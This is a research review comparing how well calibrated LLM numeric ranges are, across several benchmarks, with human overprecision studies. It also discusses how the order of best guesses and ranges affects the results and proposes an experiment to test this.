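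The ranges were wider for harder questions, but not nearly wide enough. Bahaj and colleagues divided each range's length by its larger bound and averaged the result over all levels. For GPT-4o-mini's direct answers, the average was about 0.6 for finance, 0.45 for medicine and 0.3 for general questions, so a typical finance range might run from 40 to 100 and a typical general one from 70 to 100. Four in five of the finance ranges still missed the true value.

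### Order-of-magnitude questions

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FermiEval from questions in the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is a power of ten, in this case 10¹³, and the model gives its range as two whole-number exponents. A reply of 12 and 14 means "between one trillion and 100 trillion".

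The main test covered GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, with 500 test questions and requested confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, the 99% ranges contained the truth only 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Chance moves such figures by about two points, so the dip at 95% is weak evidence of a real drop. From the 90% to the 99% level, GPT-4o-mini's coverage rose by one point instead of the nine expected from well-calibrated ranges.

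The answer format could account for some of that flatness. Suppose a model's uncertainty about an exponent follows a bell curve centred on a whole number, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its bounds should then lie 0.8 from the centre at the 90% level, 1.0 at 95% and 1.3 at 99%. All three distances round to 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model that answered in whole numbers would give the same range at each level. But that range would contain the truth on nearly every question, so rounding can't explain a coverage of 64%.

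Other parts of the prompt may have lowered coverage. One instruction was to give a single power of ten as both bounds if its probability was at least the level requested, which encourages ranges with no width. Another limited the reply to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work through questions such as the area of Pennsylvania in pennies.

### Forecasts of figures in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko tested much stronger models on material that was harder to memorize. QuantSightBench has 1,000 questions about figures in news reports from September 2025 to January 2026, and the 11 models' training data ended before that period. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a median and the 90% range the prompt asked for.

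No model's ranges contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73.6%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. GPT-5.4's ranges missed about one true value in four, when they should have missed one in ten. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, although with 1,000 questions, a gap of two or three points between models could be due to chance.

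Easy questions may have raised these figures. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer by recall, but one of their three published examples asks how many people died in the Air India crash of June 2025, and another asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035. Newspapers had published both answers before September. If 30% of the questions had answers that were already published, and GPT-5.4's ranges contained all of those answers, its coverage on the real forecasts would be (75.3 − 30)/70, or about 65%.

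**Ranges without a stated confidence level.** Qin and Andriushchenko also ran the search test without telling the model how confident to be in its ranges. Coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average interval score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4 for GPT-5.4 and from 7.0 to 10.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. Strictly speaking, a range without a stated level can't be overprecise, because there is no target coverage to compare it with. But users often receive such ranges. For example, when asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave a best guess and, unprompted, a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million around it. Judging by the two models in this test, such a range can be expected to contain the truth about two times in three.

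**Reasoning effort.** Several models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. The next table shows coverage at each setting when the model was given a short background text but could not search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
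| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

More effort clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5, and its interval score also improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained little, and GPT-5.1 gained nothing from the highest setting. The best result in the table is still more than 11 points below the target.

Access to the news archive helped the weaker open models most, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-4.7. Qin and Andriushchenko report smaller improvements for the leading commercial models, but coverage seems to have fallen for at least two of them. With search, GPT-5.1's ranges contained the truth 74.6% of the time, less than at any effort setting without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did so 68.0% of the time. New information should let a forecaster narrow a range without missing more often. The fall suggests that these models narrowed their ranges by more than the articles justified, unless the tests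 with and without search also differed in some other setting.

Across all models, coverage was about 86% when the model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the gap to harder questions, since a model keeps searching when it can't find the answer.

Most models' ranges contained over 80% of true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several models' ranges contained less than half of these larger values. Models may well misjudge the scale of large numbers, for instance by confusing millions with billions. Small numbers are also easier to cover because many are counts. If the true number of medals is 3, a range of 2 to 4 includes several of the likely outcomes.

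However, sorting the questions by their true values exaggerates the pattern. If a model forecasts 50,000 to 150,000, an outcome of 160,000 counts as a miss in the group above 100,000, while an outcome of 40,000 counts as a miss in a lower group. The top group therefore collects cases in which the outcome was surprisingly high, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would do worse there. Sorting by the model's own median would avoid this and would be more useful to someone who doesn't yet know the true value.

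A similar problem affects the finding that all the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate. Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can make the two rise together even if they are unrelated. For example, suppose a model gives a range of 50 to 150, with its midpoint at 100. If the true value is 50, the relative width is 2 and the relative error is 1, but if it is 150, they are 0.67 and 0.33, even though the range and the distance from its midpoint to the true value are the same. The models may still adapt their ranges to difficulty, as GPT-4o-mini did on exam questions, but this comparison is weaker evidence of that than it appears.

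### Later models on data analysis

Newer models still give ranges that are too narrow. *CausalDS* (2026) gave models datasets and asked them to estimate the effect of a treatment, with a 95% range. Every model's ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contained it only 46% of the time. Each run had 7 or 34 such tasks, depending on the version of the test, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a 49-point shortfall is too large to be chance.

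These ranges are only partly comparable with forecasts, because a model that analyses data can compute a range with a standard statistical formula. The range will be too narrow if the formula ignores a source of error, such as a wrong assumption about how people came to receive the treatment. This still matters to users, who would probably trust a computed range more than a guessed one.

### Whether ranges widen with the requested level

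Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three gave wider ranges at higher levels but didn't widen them enough, so the share of ranges containing the truth fell further below the stated level as that level rose. For a bell curve, a 95% range is about one and a half times as wide as an 80% range.

This seems to contradict the two earlier experiments, in which the level had hardly any effect. The most likely reason is that those experiments used older models. GPT-4o-mini was insensitive to the level in both, despite very different questions and prompts. Later models generally follow instructions better, and the seven-point gain from naming a 90% level shows that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 responded to it at least somewhat.

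Differences in method may have contributed. FermiEval used whole exponents, which could miss a moderate widening of the ranges, and Bahaj and colleagues used a correlation, which could miss even a large one. None of the three studies gave the same prompt to both generations of models, so we can't cleanly separate the improvement from the change of test. Running GPT-4o-mini on the news questions, or GPT-5.4 on the Pennsylvania pennies question with decimal exponents allowed, would be an inexpensive way to settle this.

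### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable probability distribution $F$ for the quantity but uses only a slice of it, containing a share $b$ of the probability, in each call. They call this the *perception tunnel*. In each call, the slice starts at a random cumulative probability $I$, drawn uniformly between 0 and $1-b$, and ends at $I+b$. The model then treats the slice as the whole distribution.

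For a range at level $L$, the model cuts off $(1-L)/2$ of the slice at each end. In terms of the full distribution, the bounds lie at

$$F(l)=I+\frac{b(1-L)}{2},\qquad F(u)=I+b-\frac{b(1-L)}{2}$$

The probability between them is the difference:

$$F(u)-F(l)=b-b(1-L)=bL$$

If $F$ itself is well calibrated, coverage is therefore $b\times L$. It can't exceed $b$ at any requested level, which would explain a plateau. The plateau near 65% suggests that $b$ is about 0.65, and the table compares the predictions for $b = 0.65$ with GPT-4o-mini's results on FermiEval.

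| Requested level | Predicted coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The theory's predictions are within five percentage points of the observed coverage, but this is a weak test. The theory predicts that coverage rises by only six points between the 90% and 99% confidence levels, and a constant coverage of 62% at every level fits slightly better.

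The two possibilities are much easier to tell apart at lower levels. At a level of 60%, the tunnel predicts 39% coverage, while a model that ignores the level should stay near 62%. Bahaj and colleagues tested the same model at that level and found 69% coverage on general questions, or 81% with step-by-step reasoning. The value of $b$ may differ between sets of questions, but no value can produce this result, because $b$ is at most 1 and so the tunnel's coverage can't exceed the requested level. This simple form of the tunnel therefore doesn't describe GPT-4o-mini on exam questions. It better fits the later models on news questions, where coverage was below the target at every level and the shortfall grew with the level.

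Epstein and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that depends on written reasoning. Once a model has written one line of reasoning that supports an answer, its uncertainty no longer includes the chance that another line would have led to a different answer. A model estimating how many pennies would cover a state might assume that each penny occupies a square of a certain size, then give a range that allows for errors in the state's area but not in that assumption. This is plausible, but it implies that reasoning should lower coverage. Step-by-step reasoning instead raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on all three sets of questions, and higher reasoning effort raised coverage for three of the four models on news questions, so better estimates must have outweighed any narrowing of the ranges.

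### Narrow reporting or wrong beliefs

Another explanation gives exactly the same coverage as the tunnel. Say a model is badly mistaken on a share $e$ of the questions, so that its ranges there always miss, and perfectly calibrated on the rest. Its coverage is

$$(1-e)L+e\times 0=(1-e)L$$

With $e=0.35$, this is 58.5% at the 90% level and 64.4% at 99%, the same as the tunnel gives with $b=0.65$. We can't tell from coverage alone whether a model's range reports too little of a sound belief or accurately reports an unsound one. The difference matters to users because moderate widening fixes the first fault, but a range centred on the wrong power of ten would have to be uselessly wide to contain the truth.

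Judging by their size, at least some of the misses must be plain mistakes. The interval score for a 99% range is its width plus 200 times the distance by which it misses. GPT-4o-mini's average score at that level was 237.6, measured in powers of ten. Even if its ranges were ten powers of ten wide on average, that score implies that the missed answers lay about three powers of ten outside them, a factor of more than a thousand. If the tunnel hypothesis holds and the model's full belief is bell-shaped, misses average only about 0.6 standard deviations. Misses this large would then require a standard deviation of more than five powers of ten, which is hard to believe for questions about pennies and soup cans. A few questions with huge answers may dominate the average, since the set allows answers up to 10¹⁰⁰, so the typical miss could be much smaller.

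The news forecasts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-5.4 had an interval score of 7.3. If the upper bound of its typical range is twice the lower bound, this score implies that the values it missed were outside the range by an average factor of nearly four. Confusing thousands with millions would add heavily to that average.

Models also centre their estimates wrongly when they give a full probability distribution. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for distributions for 178 statistics they are unlikely to have memorized, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. In all three fields tested, the true value fell in the lowest quarter of the model's distribution more than a quarter of the time, so the models tended to overestimate, which would not happen if they had only trimmed both tails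 of a sound distribution.

The distributions were also too narrow for company finance. Even with the best models, a range had to extend about three standard deviations on each side to include 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a normal distribution. For salaries, the distributions were more often too wide. Renda and colleagues also compared different ways of asking for a distribution, including a request for five percentiles, and found no important difference between them.

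Bahaj and colleagues added hints to their prompts, each giving a range after the words "I think the answer should be". They meant the hints to mislead but generated them around the correct answer, so the hints carried real information. With these hints, the share of GPT-4o-mini's ranges that contained the correct answer rose from 18% to 50% on finance questions. This is further evidence that the model's original ranges were in the wrong place, although it may have copied some of the suggested ranges.

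Other results suggest that models state ranges that are too narrow. In *CausalDS*, only 27% of the ranges that missed the true effect did so because the estimate was shifted. The rest were centred in about the right place but were too narrow. On FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues tried building ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, among other corrections. At the 99% level, these ranges contained the true answer 90% of the time instead of 64%, which suggests that the model's probabilities were more spread out than its written ranges.

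*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) also found that a model's hidden states contain information about how much its sampled answers will vary. A small predictor trained on those states gave 90% ranges that contained 90% to 91% of the model's own samples. These ranges can still miss the true value, because a model can repeat the same wrong number in every sample. But the result makes it unlikely that models state overly narrow ranges only because they lack internal information about how much their answers vary.

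Stated ranges probably miss the truth for different reasons on different tasks. On finance questions and puzzles, misread units and faulty calculations produce ranges that are far from the correct answer. In data analysis, a model can start from a good estimate but understate its uncertainty.

An evaluator could measure the mixture by calling the model repeatedly. For a belief centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a tunnel with $b=0.65$, the 90% ranges should vary from call to call, between 63–106 and 94–137, because the slice starts at a random point. If the truth is 120, some of the ranges will contain it and others won't. A model with a settled but mistaken belief would give much the same range every time and always miss on the same side. An evaluator who keeps the individual replies can check this for each question without a theory of what happens inside the model.

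### Comparison with people

People do no better on general-knowledge questions. *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, a 2008 review by Moore and Healy, reports that people's 90% ranges contain the correct answer less than half the time. The 98% ranges given by Alpert and Raiffa's first group of students contained it 54% of the time, fairly close to the 65% for small models' 99% ranges on FermiEval.

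The closest human comparison to the news forecasts comes from software projects. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken's *Better Sure than Safe?* compared predicted and actual working hours for 195 activities in 13 student projects. The students' 90% ranges contained the actual figure 62% of the time, about the same as DeepSeek v3.2 on news questions and well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Professionals on three commercial projects did worse. The actual hours were supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside their ranges, but the ranges contained the actual figure only 21%, 33% and 44% of the time.

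The people and models answered different questions, so these figures don't show that current models judge uncertainty better than people. Coverage depends heavily on the questions, and GPT-4o-mini's varied from 19% on finance to 80% on general knowledge. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and the same access to the news.

Like the older models, people in one study gave ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level was requested. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 computer science students, in four groups, to predict the hours they would need for a programming task, and requested a different confidence level from each group. The median width was 0.8 times the best estimate in the group asked for 50% ranges and 0.7 times in the groups asked for 75%, 90% and 99%. If 0.8 was right for 50%, the 99% ranges should have been about 3.1 times the best estimate.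 Each student was given only one level, as is a model that receives each request in a separate call. Jørgensen and colleagues expect that most people would widen their ranges if asked for two levels side by side.

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, asked people who had given 90% ranges how likely those ranges were to contain the truth. They sometimes answered 50% or less, and even that was too high. None of the three model studies included this follow-up question, which would show whether a model that writes a narrow 90% range would also give it a 90% probability in a new call.

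If the width of ranges hardly depends on the confidence level requested, overprecision should be smaller at lower levels, and it often is. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people's 50% ranges contained the truth 46.6% of the time on politically charged topics and 42.0% of the time on a question about their own performance. Alpert and Raiffa's students are an exception, since their 50% ranges contained the truth only a third of the time. On exam questions, GPT-4o-mini's 60% ranges contained the truth more than 60% of the time.

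People may also prefer narrow ranges to avoid looking incompetent. One software developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that a very wide range would be seen as a sign of incompetence and would give the project manager no useful information. Training that rewards answers people find helpful could also lead models to give narrow ranges, but none of the studies of models tested this.

Whether wrong beliefs explain overprecision has also been studied in people. In *Wide of the Mark* (2015), Moore, Carter and Yang asked people about chance events with known probabilities, so nobody could be mistaken about the facts. People spread their probabilities too widely, whereas a general habit of giving narrow ranges would have made them spread their probabilities too little. In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (2022), Moore concludes that overprecision comes from neglecting the many ways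 in which one could be wrong. Researchers could easily run a similar experiment on models by describing a random process completely, asking for a 90% range, and comparing the answer with the exact range. If a model gave accurate ranges there but its ranges on news questions contained the truth too rarely, that would suggest missing knowledge rather than a general tendency to report ranges that are too narrow.

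## Asking for the best guess or the range first

A forecaster who wants both a best guess and a range can ask for either first. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that ranges are too narrow because people start from a best guess and adjust too little. If so, asking for the guess first should make the ranges worse, or at least no better. Psychologists have tested this order and several other ways of asking for a range. Some of these methods raised coverage considerably, but a wider range did not always mean that the person felt less sure.

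### Writing down a guess before the range

In *Overconfidence in Estimation*, Block and Harper (1991) asked people, mostly psychology students, to give ranges for quantities they had probably never observed, such as the area of Singapore. Some people gave only a range. Others first wrote down a best guess or read another participant's guess. In one experiment, another group was told to think of a guess and keep it in mind without writing it down. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value, with the lowest and highest figures where results differed between groups.

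| What people did before giving the range | 50% ranges | 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 34–35% |
| Kept their own guess in mind | – | 35% |
| Wrote down their own guess | 42–47% | 40–45% |
| Read another person's guess | 27–33% | 31–35% |

Writing down a guess raised coverage by 5 to 12 points, whereas insufficient adjustment from the guess would have lowered it. Reading another person's guess pulled the ranges toward that guess but did not reliably lower coverage compared with giving only a range. Anchoring therefore affected where people placed their ranges, but does not seem to explain why the ranges were too narrow.

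Block and Harper suggest that writing down a guess makes people realize how little they know. On a ten-point scale, people rated their ability to estimate the quantity at 3.5 after writing a guess, 4.3 without a guess and 5.1 after reading someone else's. However, thinking about one's ability may not be enough to improve coverage. Among people who gave only a range, those who first rated their ability gave wider ranges. Their upper bound was typically 4.7 times the lower one, compared with 3.5 times for those who didn't, but coverage was about 34% to 35% in both groups.

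Writing down a guess also corrected only a small part of the overprecision. In one experiment, it raised the typical ratio of the upper bound to the lower from 3.9 to 5.6, and the share of 90% ranges that contained the true value from 35% to 44%. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the upper bound would have had to be roughly 130 times the lower one for that share to reach 90%.

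These results conflict with a 2008 study by Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg, in which ranges became narrower after an initial estimate. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues mention the study in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* One suggested reason for the conflict is that experts and novices respond differently. Block and Harper's experiments compare giving a guess with giving none, so they don't show what happens when the guess comes after the range.

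### Separate questions for each bound

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) varied how they asked for a range, such as one for the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. One version asked for two years with an 80% chance of having the right one between them. The other asked for a year so early that there was a 90% chance the flight came later, and then for a year so late that there was a 90% chance it came earlier. Both versions define an 80% range, but the ranges contained the right answer 39% of the time with the single question and 57% with separate questions. Adding a question about the median reduced overprecision further.

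Soll and Klayman found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. This fits the coverage figure for the single question, because if errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range with 40% of the correct width will contain the truth 39% of the time. By the same calculation, 57% coverage means the ranges had about 62% of the correct width, so asking separate questions only partly corrected the overprecision.

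Coverage can fall short even if ranges have the right width on average. Suppose half of a person's 90% ranges are half as wide as they should be, and the other half are one and a half times as wide. The narrow ranges will contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99% of the time. Overall coverage will be only 79%, because the narrow ranges lose more coverage than the wide ones gain. Soll and Klayman conclude that this variation contributes to overprecision, but that the main cause is consistently narrow ranges.

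### Judging a range that already exists

A person can also start with a range and say how likely it is to contain the truth. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that people were overconfident when they produced ranges, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged the probability of the same ranges. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar contrast in an experiment comparing two groups. Block and Harper calculate that the 80% ranges people produced in that experiment contained the truth 52% of the time.

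Winman, Hansson and Juslin turned this into a procedure for obtaining a range at a chosen confidence level. Suppose a 90% range is wanted and the first proposal is 40 to 60. If the forecaster thinks this has a 70% chance of containing the truth, the next proposal is wider, perhaps 30 to 70. If the forecaster gives that 95%, the next is slightly narrower, and so on until the answer is 90%. According to *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), the resulting ranges were less overprecise than those people produced directly. But people's ranges became too narrow again when they went back to the ordinary format.

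Haran and colleagues tested a method that makes people consider every possible value. It divides the whole scale into bins, and the person gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. A program then builds a 90% range by starting with the most probable bin and adding its neighbours until the total reaches 90%. For example, someone predicting a temperature might put 10% on 50–59°F, 25% on 60–69°F, 45% on 70–79°F and 20% on 80–89°F. The three most probable bins add up to 90%, so the range is 60–89°F.

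In the first experiment, 103 residents of Pittsburgh predicted the city's high temperature a month ahead in three formats. Coverage was 74% for 90% ranges from a single question, 74% for separate 5% and 95% bounds, and 88% for the bins. In the second experiment, different groups predicted the temperature in Washington, DC. Coverage was 29% for ranges from a single question and 74% for the bins.

The differences between formats are more informative than the absolute figures. Everyone in an experiment predicted the temperature on one of a few days, and those days were within ten degrees of each other, so unusual weather would have lowered coverage for nearly everyone. The 88% therefore isn't evidence that the method is well calibrated in general. The 74% in Washington is also well short of the target.

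It is also unclear why separate bounds did not help in Pittsburgh, when they helped so much in Soll and Klayman's experiment. Each resident used all three formats, so thinking about the bins may have widened a range given later. Haran and colleagues randomized the order of the formats but did not record it, so nobody can check this. They did report this effect in their third experiment, but Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, could not reproduce it in what they considered a cleaner test.

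### Wider ranges without more doubt

Hu and Simmons argue that the bins can widen a range without making anyone less confident. A person who sees ten bins may feel obliged to put something in each of them, even those that seem impossible. Suppose someone is sure that a temperature will be in one of two adjacent ten-degree bins and thinks each is equally likely. The 90% range is 18 degrees wide. If the person instead puts a token 2% in each of the other eight bins and 42% in each of the two plausible ones, the program has to add three of the token bins to reach 90%. The range becomes 50 degrees wide, although the person's opinion may be the same.

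To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured confidence with the same question in every group. In one study, football fans predicted how many points a team would score, then gave the probability that their prediction was within five points of the result. They gave 60.5% on average, but only 37.7% of predictions were that close. Filling in bins before this question raised the stated probability by about four percentage points compared with doing neither task. In most of the studies where Hu and Simmons could compare ranges, the bins did produce wider ones, as Haran and colleagues had found.

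Their third study tested whether the order of the guess and the range matters. The 1,816 participants estimated, for example, what percentage of respondents preferred Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some gave a best guess before a 90% range or a set of bin probabilities, some gave it afterwards, and a control group gave only the guess. Assigning bin probabilities raised participants' stated probability that their guess was close. The increase over the control group was 4.2 points when the guess came first and 4.6 points when it came last. Giving a 90% range had no detectable effect in either order. Best guesses were only 0.8 points more accurate when people made them first, and the evidence for this difference was borderline (p = 0.047).

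This is better evidence about order than a comparison between a guess and no guess, and it suggests that order has little effect on how sure people feel about their guess. But it doesn't settle which order gives better coverage, because Hu and Simmons mainly measured confidence in the guess. They chose this measure because, in the football study, people's willingness to bet on their predictions was almost unrelated to the width of their 90% ranges (a correlation of −0.05) but was correlated with their stated confidence (0.28).

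Even if Hu and Simmons are right, the bins may still be useful to someone who only needs a range that contains the truth. People who put 2% on outcomes they consider impossible may get better coverage because such outcomes happen more often than they expect. But the choice of bins influences the answer. Haran and colleagues found that the width of the range changed with the size of the bins, and an evaluator could get almost any width by adding enough bins that each receive a small nominal probability.

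### What the theories predict about order

The theory of adjustment from a best guess predicts that stating a guess first will narrow the range or leave it unchanged, and that a guess kept in mind will act much like a written one. Block and Harper's results contradict the first prediction, and they also found a difference between written and unwritten guesses. Adjustment may still contribute to overprecision, particularly if Heywood-Smith and colleagues' result holds for experts, but it can't be the whole explanation.

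**Small samples from memory.** Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) proposed that people process the cases they remember without bias but wrongly assume that a small sample represents the whole population. For example, someone estimating the population of an unfamiliar city might recall three similar cities and use the smallest and largest as the bounds. If the unfamiliar city comes from the same population as $n$ remembered ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ cities. It falls outside the range only if it is the smallest or largest, so

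$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

A range based on three remembered cities has 50% coverage, and it takes 19 cities to reach 90%. This simple version of the theory also explains why asking for more certainty may not widen the range, since a person who has already used the smallest and largest examples they remember has no more extreme ones to add.

The theory explains why people do better at judging ranges. Suppose a given range contains 60% of all similar cities. A person who recalls three of them at random might find one, two or all three inside the range, but over many questions the share will average 60%. Small samples make these judgments vary widely, but they don't make them too high on average.

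The effect of separate questions depends on whether people combine what they remember. If someone recalls three cities for the lower bound, then three more for the upper bound, and uses all six for the upper bound, the chance of a miss is 1/4 + 1/7, or 39%, so coverage rises from 50% to 61%. If they forget the first three, coverage stays at 50%. A best guess could also help with a single range question. If someone recalls three cities for the guess and three more for the range, and uses all six for the range, coverage would rise to 5/7, or 71%. But this should happen whether or not the person writes the guess down, so the theory doesn't explain why Block and Harper found a benefit only from written guesses.

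**A preference for informative ranges.** People may give narrow ranges because wide ones seem unhelpful. According to a project summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, people judging others' ranges sometimes prefer a narrow one that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. In the project's model, each range represents a bell curve, and the judge prefers the range whose curve is higher at the true value. Suppose the truth is 52 and the two ranges are 40 to 50 and 0 to 100. If the judge takes them for 50% ranges, the narrow one's curve is about six times as high at 52. If the judge takes them for 90% ranges, the wide one's curve is higher. Someone who expects the judge to assume 50% ranges therefore has good reason to give a narrow range, whatever confidence level the experimenter requested.

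This theory could explain why a written guess helps when an unwritten one does not. People who have written "700 square kilometres" have already told the reader something precise, so they can give a wider range. If they only think of the guess, the range is all the reader gets. The theory also predicts better calibration when people judge a given range, because they can't make it more informative by narrowing it.

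| | Range after a written guess | Range after an unwritten guess | Probability given to an existing range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Narrower or unchanged | Same as written | Too cautious |
| Small samples | Wider if people combine their memories | Same as written | About right on average |
| Informativeness | Wider | Unchanged | Closer to the truth |
| Usual result | Wider | Unchanged | Nearly free of overconfidence |

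The informativeness theory fits these results best, but it is flexible, and Block and Harper did not set out to test it. The evidence on unwritten guesses comes from one group of 40 people, and nobody can check whether they kept a guess in mind as they were supposed to. If many didn't, the results would also fit the small-samples explanation.

### How models judge a range of fixed width

In LifeEval, the lifespan test that Michael and colleagues developed, models judge a range of fixed width instead of producing their own. The range extends 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, called the radius, on either side of the model's guess of the age at death. Researchers can make a question harder by reducing the radius, without changing anything else about it.

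The researchers could calculate the true probability from official US life tables, so they did not have to wait for anyone to die. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a person of the given sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For someone now aged $a$, the probability of dying within $r$ years of the guess $\hat y$ is

$$p=\sum_{i=\hat y-r}^{\hat y+r}q_i\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

counting only ages from $a$ onwards. The product is the chance of surviving to age $i$.

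Between the smallest and largest radius, the models' stated confidence rose by only 46 percentage points, while the true probability rose by 82. The models were about 25 points too confident at a radius of one year but underconfident at 20 years, where they gave 80.5% on average and the true probability was 92.0%. Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the *hard-easy effect*, and it is well known in people.

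Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical. If a respondent judges difficulty imprecisely, their stated confidence varies less than the true probability and tends to stay near the middle. They can then look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one without any general wish to appear certain. An evaluator who tests a model at only one level of difficulty therefore can't tell whether it is overconfident in general.

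Reasoning models did much better than the others, which the researchers call chat models. The table shows averages for the two groups.

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| True probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.17 | 0.73 |

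The last row shows how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable probability of success falls. A slope of 0 means that confidence tracks difficulty perfectly, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 80%, was practically unrelated to how hard the question was.

Both groups made good guesses, with average success probabilities only a few points below the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would have had. The chat models' overconfidence therefore came mainly from misjudging the uncertainty around a sensible guess. On the finance questions and order-of-magnitude puzzles, by contrast, models' ranges seemed to be in the wrong place.

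Whether reasoning caused the better calibration is less clear. The chat models, too, had instructions to think step by step, so both groups could write out some reasoning. The chat group also included older and smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap between some individual models was much smaller. For example, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.085, and Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, had 0.063. Michael and colleagues add that the life tables may have been in the models' training data. A reasoning model could calculate the probability from memorized tables, which would be impossible for most forecasts.

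The results at the 20-year radius suggest that models, like people, may behave differently when they judge ranges than when they produce them. On average, the models gave 80.5% to ranges that should have received 92.0%. Widening those ranges until the models gave them 90% would have left them too wide for that level. But in the coverage tests of the previous section, the 90% ranges that models produced were too narrow. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the questions and most of the models were different.

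### A point estimate before a list

Jhang tested a point-first format in a small pilot, in which GPT-4o mini committed to a point estimate before listing five weighted candidates. The model's average error fell from 19.3 to about 7 points. Each cell contained only four items, so a 49-point improvement on a single item would be enough to produce the whole drop.

The pilot measured the accuracy of the estimates but not how often a range contained the truth. If a point-first format leads the model to make a better guess but then list candidates very close to it, the combined estimate will be more accurate, but the spread of the candidates will understate the uncertainty. One of Jhang's point-first formats also requires the candidates to be in non-decreasing order. A test of the effect of the point guess alone would have to keep that instruction the same in both conditions.

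### An experiment on order in models

Neither LifeEval nor Jhang's pilot compares ranges that a model writes before its best guess with ranges it writes afterwards. The human results may not apply to models, since two of the proposed explanations depend on people noticing their own ignorance or wanting to seem informative. A model may have learned similar habits from human text, but order could also affect its answers for a simpler reason, which is that whatever it writes first becomes part of the input for the rest.

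This could make a range worse even if the model judges the width correctly. Suppose a model's belief about a quantity is well calibrated and follows a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The correct 90% range is 67 to 133. If the software samples the guess at random from this belief, the guess might be 120, and the model might then write a range of the same width around it, from 87 to 153. Averaged over all possible guesses, coverage would be 76% instead of 90%. Using the most probable answer as the guess would avoid the loss in this example.

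Ownership bias could also lead a model to give a narrower range around a guess it has just written. In people, writing down a guess seemed to widen the range.

A direct test would give the same model the same questions in separate calls, using five formats:

- a 90% range alone
- a best guess followed by a 90% range
- a 90% range followed by a best guess
- a 90% range after the prompt presents the model's guess from an earlier call as someone else's proposal
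- the 5% and 95% bounds, each in its own call

The wording should otherwise be identical, and in the two formats that ask for both a guess and a range, the model shouldn't see the second request until it has answered the first, so that it can't prepare for both at once. The answers should be positive numbers, so that the interval score can be used on a logarithmic scale, and should have become known only after the model's training.

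If a reasoning model works out a best guess in its reasoning before it writes anything else, the order of the final answers hardly matters, and the experiment would find no effect because the guess came first in both conditions. The researcher could turn reasoning off where possible. Otherwise, they could check whether a guess appears in the reasoning before the range and analyse those replies separately.

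The experiment would need only about 470 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in overall coverage at the usual significance level. This assumes that changing the order turns a hit into a miss, or a miss into a hit, on 15% of questions. Asking each question several times in the same format would also show how much the ranges vary between calls.

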